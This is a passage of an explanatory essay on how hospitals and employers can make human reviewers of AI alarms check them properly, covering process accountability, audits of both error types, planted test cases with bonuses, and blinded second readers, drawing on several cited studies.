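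Withholding a risk score has a clearer drawback, because the reviewer loses information. That can only make her decisions worse unless she faces an extra penalty for overriding. If she does, hiding scores near the threshold may be worthwhile, since those scores are the least useful for deciding what to do and can still frighten her into acting.

McLaughlin and Spiess support this with theory, not a trial. The German screening software is broadly similar, since it leaves examinations with intermediate scores unmarked. But leaving an examination unmarked may not protect the radiologist if the hidden score is still on file and a patient's lawyer can obtain it. She may also treat an unmarked examination as an all-clear, which would give her an excuse for missing a tumour. The hospital would have to explain why its software didn't flag a tumour that it had rated as quite likely.

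### Judging the reasoning and not the result

Process accountability means judging people on how they reached a decision rather than how it turned out. A reviewer who carefully checked an alarm and had good reasons to dismiss it would not be faulted if the threat proved real, but one who confirmed an alarm without checking it would be, even if the alarm was correct. This could reduce both fear of blame and inattention.

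The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it improves thinking only under certain conditions. People are most self-critical if they know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience. The audience should care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. People should also not know what the audience thinks, because they tend to move towards its view if they do. A reviewer who can see that their manager dreads missed threats can therefore easily please the manager by agreeing with the alarm.

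In experiments by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996), people who expected to justify their method generally made better probability judgements than people who had to answer only for their results. Later studies are less favourable. In 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that having to justify their method helped people in simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Reading a scan is probably closer to a complex task, because radiologists recognise patterns that they can't easily put into words.

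Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) followed more than a thousand forecasters for ten months. Those held accountable for their results were more accurate than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters eventually learn how every question turned out and reviewers don't, so judging reviewers on the results that are known would bring back the imbalance in blame between misses and false alarms. None of these studies involved AI alarms, so their relevance to reviewers is an inference.

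The assessor should read each file without knowing what happened next, so that the outcome doesn't affect her judgement of the reasoning. The files should be a random sample, because an assessor who sees only cases that ended in disaster can guess the outcome.

Reviewers should also have to explain confirming an alarm as fully as overriding one. If only overrides require a written reason, the extra work penalises disagreement. Requiring the same explanation for both avoids this, but it takes time on every case, and senior staff have to read some of the explanations.

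### Auditing both kinds of error

If a hospital investigates only missed cancers, its radiologists learn to fear missing a cancer but not confirming a false alarm. It could instead audit a random sample of both confirmed and dismissed alarms. Gaube and colleagues describe several layers of oversight, in which a senior radiologist might audit individual decisions while developers watch for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy.

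An audit has to measure more than how often people agree with the machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people can do well by always following an accurate system, without exercising any judgement. It distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. An auditor needs to measure how often each occurs, which requires knowing the correct answers.

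Confirmed alarms that lead to a quick test are the easiest to check. Dismissed alarms take longer, although a second expert can reread a sample at once. No audit can show which jailed defendants would have come to court. If the hospital can calculate a false alarm rate, it should publish the figure, since mock jurors in the brain bleed case were more lenient because they knew the rate.

### Paying people to check an accurate machine

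Paying reviewers for accuracy does less to prevent inattention as the machine improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI system's answers. The system is wrong with probability p, and the worker's effort, e, ranges from 0 to 1. In a simple version of the model, e is also her chance of catching an error, and the effort costs her e²/2.

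If she earns R for every right answer, effort adds R × p × e to her expected pay, because it makes a difference only when the system is wrong. She therefore chooses

e = R × p

To make her catch half of the errors, the employer has to raise R every time the system improves.

| AI error rate | Pay needed per right answer | Bonus needed per planted case, if 5% are planted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
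| 1% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 10 |

Ordinary spot checks don't help, since nearly all the answers the employer checks will be right whether or not the reviewer looked at them. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero. They call this incentive collapse.

Their remedy is to plant some cases in which the system's answer is deliberately wrong, and to pay a bonus when the worker corrects one. If s is the share of planted cases and b is the bonus, she chooses

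e = s × b

When 5% of cases are planted, a bonus of 10 is enough to get the reviewer to check every case, however accurate the system is, because she can't tell which cases are planted.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea on a survey and a set of protein data, where it cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by roughly 70–80%. But the workers were simulated and responded to money exactly as assumed in the model, and real reviewers might learn to recognise planted cases. The best cases to plant are probably the system's own past mistakes, which look natural because they are real errors. Old cases are also safer, since a false output on a current patient's scan could lead to a needless biopsy.

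If a reviewer can only confirm or dismiss alarms, she could collect every bonus for planted false alarms by dismissing everything. The employer therefore has to plant threats too, and reward her for confirming them. Airports already plant threats by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, but this tests only whether screeners miss threats.

### What 20 planted false alarms can show

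Suppose a batch of 200 alarms contains 20 planted false ones, and a reviewer confirms all 20. A reviewer who dismissed 14% of such alarms on average would have only a 5% chance of confirming them all. Her manager can therefore conclude that she rarely, if ever, dismisses false alarms of this kind, and that her review adds very little.

The result doesn't show whether she is tired, frightened or convinced that the machine's judgement is better than hers. A record of her first readings would help. If she marked most of the 20 as harmless before seeing the alarms, then confirmed the alarms anyway, inattention is not the explanation.

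If she dismisses 12 of the 20, she catches about 60% of such false alarms, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 36% to 81%. Someone who dismissed 60% of all alarms at random would get the same result, so the manager also needs planted real alarms, say ten in the batch.

| Planted false alarms dismissed | Planted real alarms dismissed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | She dismisses everything |
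| 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 | She is guessing |
| 12 of 20 | 0 of 10 | She can tell many false alarms from real ones |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | She confirms everything |

In the third row, her review is clearly worth having. If one in twelve of the other 170 alarms is real, about 156 are false, and at the same rate she would spare about 94 people needless action. But ten cases are too few to rule out a serious weakness, as she might still miss up to a quarter of real threats.

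The 30 planted cases would take up 15% of her work and could damage morale if staff see them as traps. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know where the system was weak and to contribute something meaningful. Telling reviewers afterwards which cases were planted, and what the software had got wrong, would at least teach them something useful.

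### A second reader who does not know the source

When a reviewer and the machine disagree, a hospital can ask a second reviewer to decide without telling her which opinion was the machine's. She then can't defer to the machine, nobody can say that she knowingly overrode it, and the first reviewer is no longer solely responsible for the decision.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar arrangement, in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen no AI advice breaks the tie. If each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the final answer is right 93% of the time. About 26% of cases need the second person.

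Berger and colleagues tested this arrangement by combining more than 41,000 answers that people had already given, not by running it live. The answers came from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. In all ten, the tie-break method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22–49% of cases.

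The tie-break method raised accuracy mainly by making better use of an AI system that was right 77% of the time, not by reducing deference. When the AI correctly disagreed with a person's answer, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tie-break method sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break method did worse than advice by about 12 percentage points, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. The overall gain may not hold where most alarms are false.

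Concealing whether a finding came from an AI system or a person is feasible. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed findings from either an AI system or a junior colleague. They identified the source correctly in 27% of cases, got it wrong in 25% and were unsure about the rest.

But concealment doesn't always help. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that software or a colleague had already marked. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was software or a colleague, and 13.6% when they didn't. They were also more likely to overturn a wrong reading by the software than an equally wrong one by a colleague. They knew how the software had performed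 and apparently treated its marks with suspicion. The study took place outside normal practice, so a wrong override had no consequences for the radiologists.

Distrust of the software can also do harm. The second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the software had correctly marked. Sossavi and colleagues also cite research on a Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists discussing whether to recall a woman gave less weight to the software's flags than to a colleague's. Hiding whether a flag came from the software or a person should therefore help where people defer to the software or ignore it unfairly, but do harm where their distrust is justified.

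The arrangement also needs more staff for disputed cases. In the same Swedish trial, software replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram, which sent 38% more cases to a joint discussion.

### When a dismissed alarm still ends a career

Suppose a reviewer's penalty is 1 unit for confirming a false alarm and 1,000 units for dismissing a real one. For an alarm with a 2% chance of being real, her expected penalty is 20 units if she dismisses it and about 1 unit if she confirms it. To make dismissing worthwhile, her employer would have to reward each correct dismissal with about 19 units. Few employers would offer that much, and a small bonus for planted cases would not change her decision.

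Changing the order of work doesn't help a reader judge independently, because she can still switch to the machine's answer at the end. A second reader will be just as cautious if the hospital punishes whoever signs off on dismissing an alarm. A favourable review of the first reader's reasoning won't reassure her if she expects the hospital to sack her anyway once the case reaches the newspapers.

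The hospital therefore has to decide, before a miss happens, how it will treat the person responsible. It could promise that she will keep her job if an assessor who doesn't know the outcome finds her reasoning sound. Legal protection for documented overrides would make that promise easier to keep, but the hospital cannot promise how a licensing body or the press will treat her.
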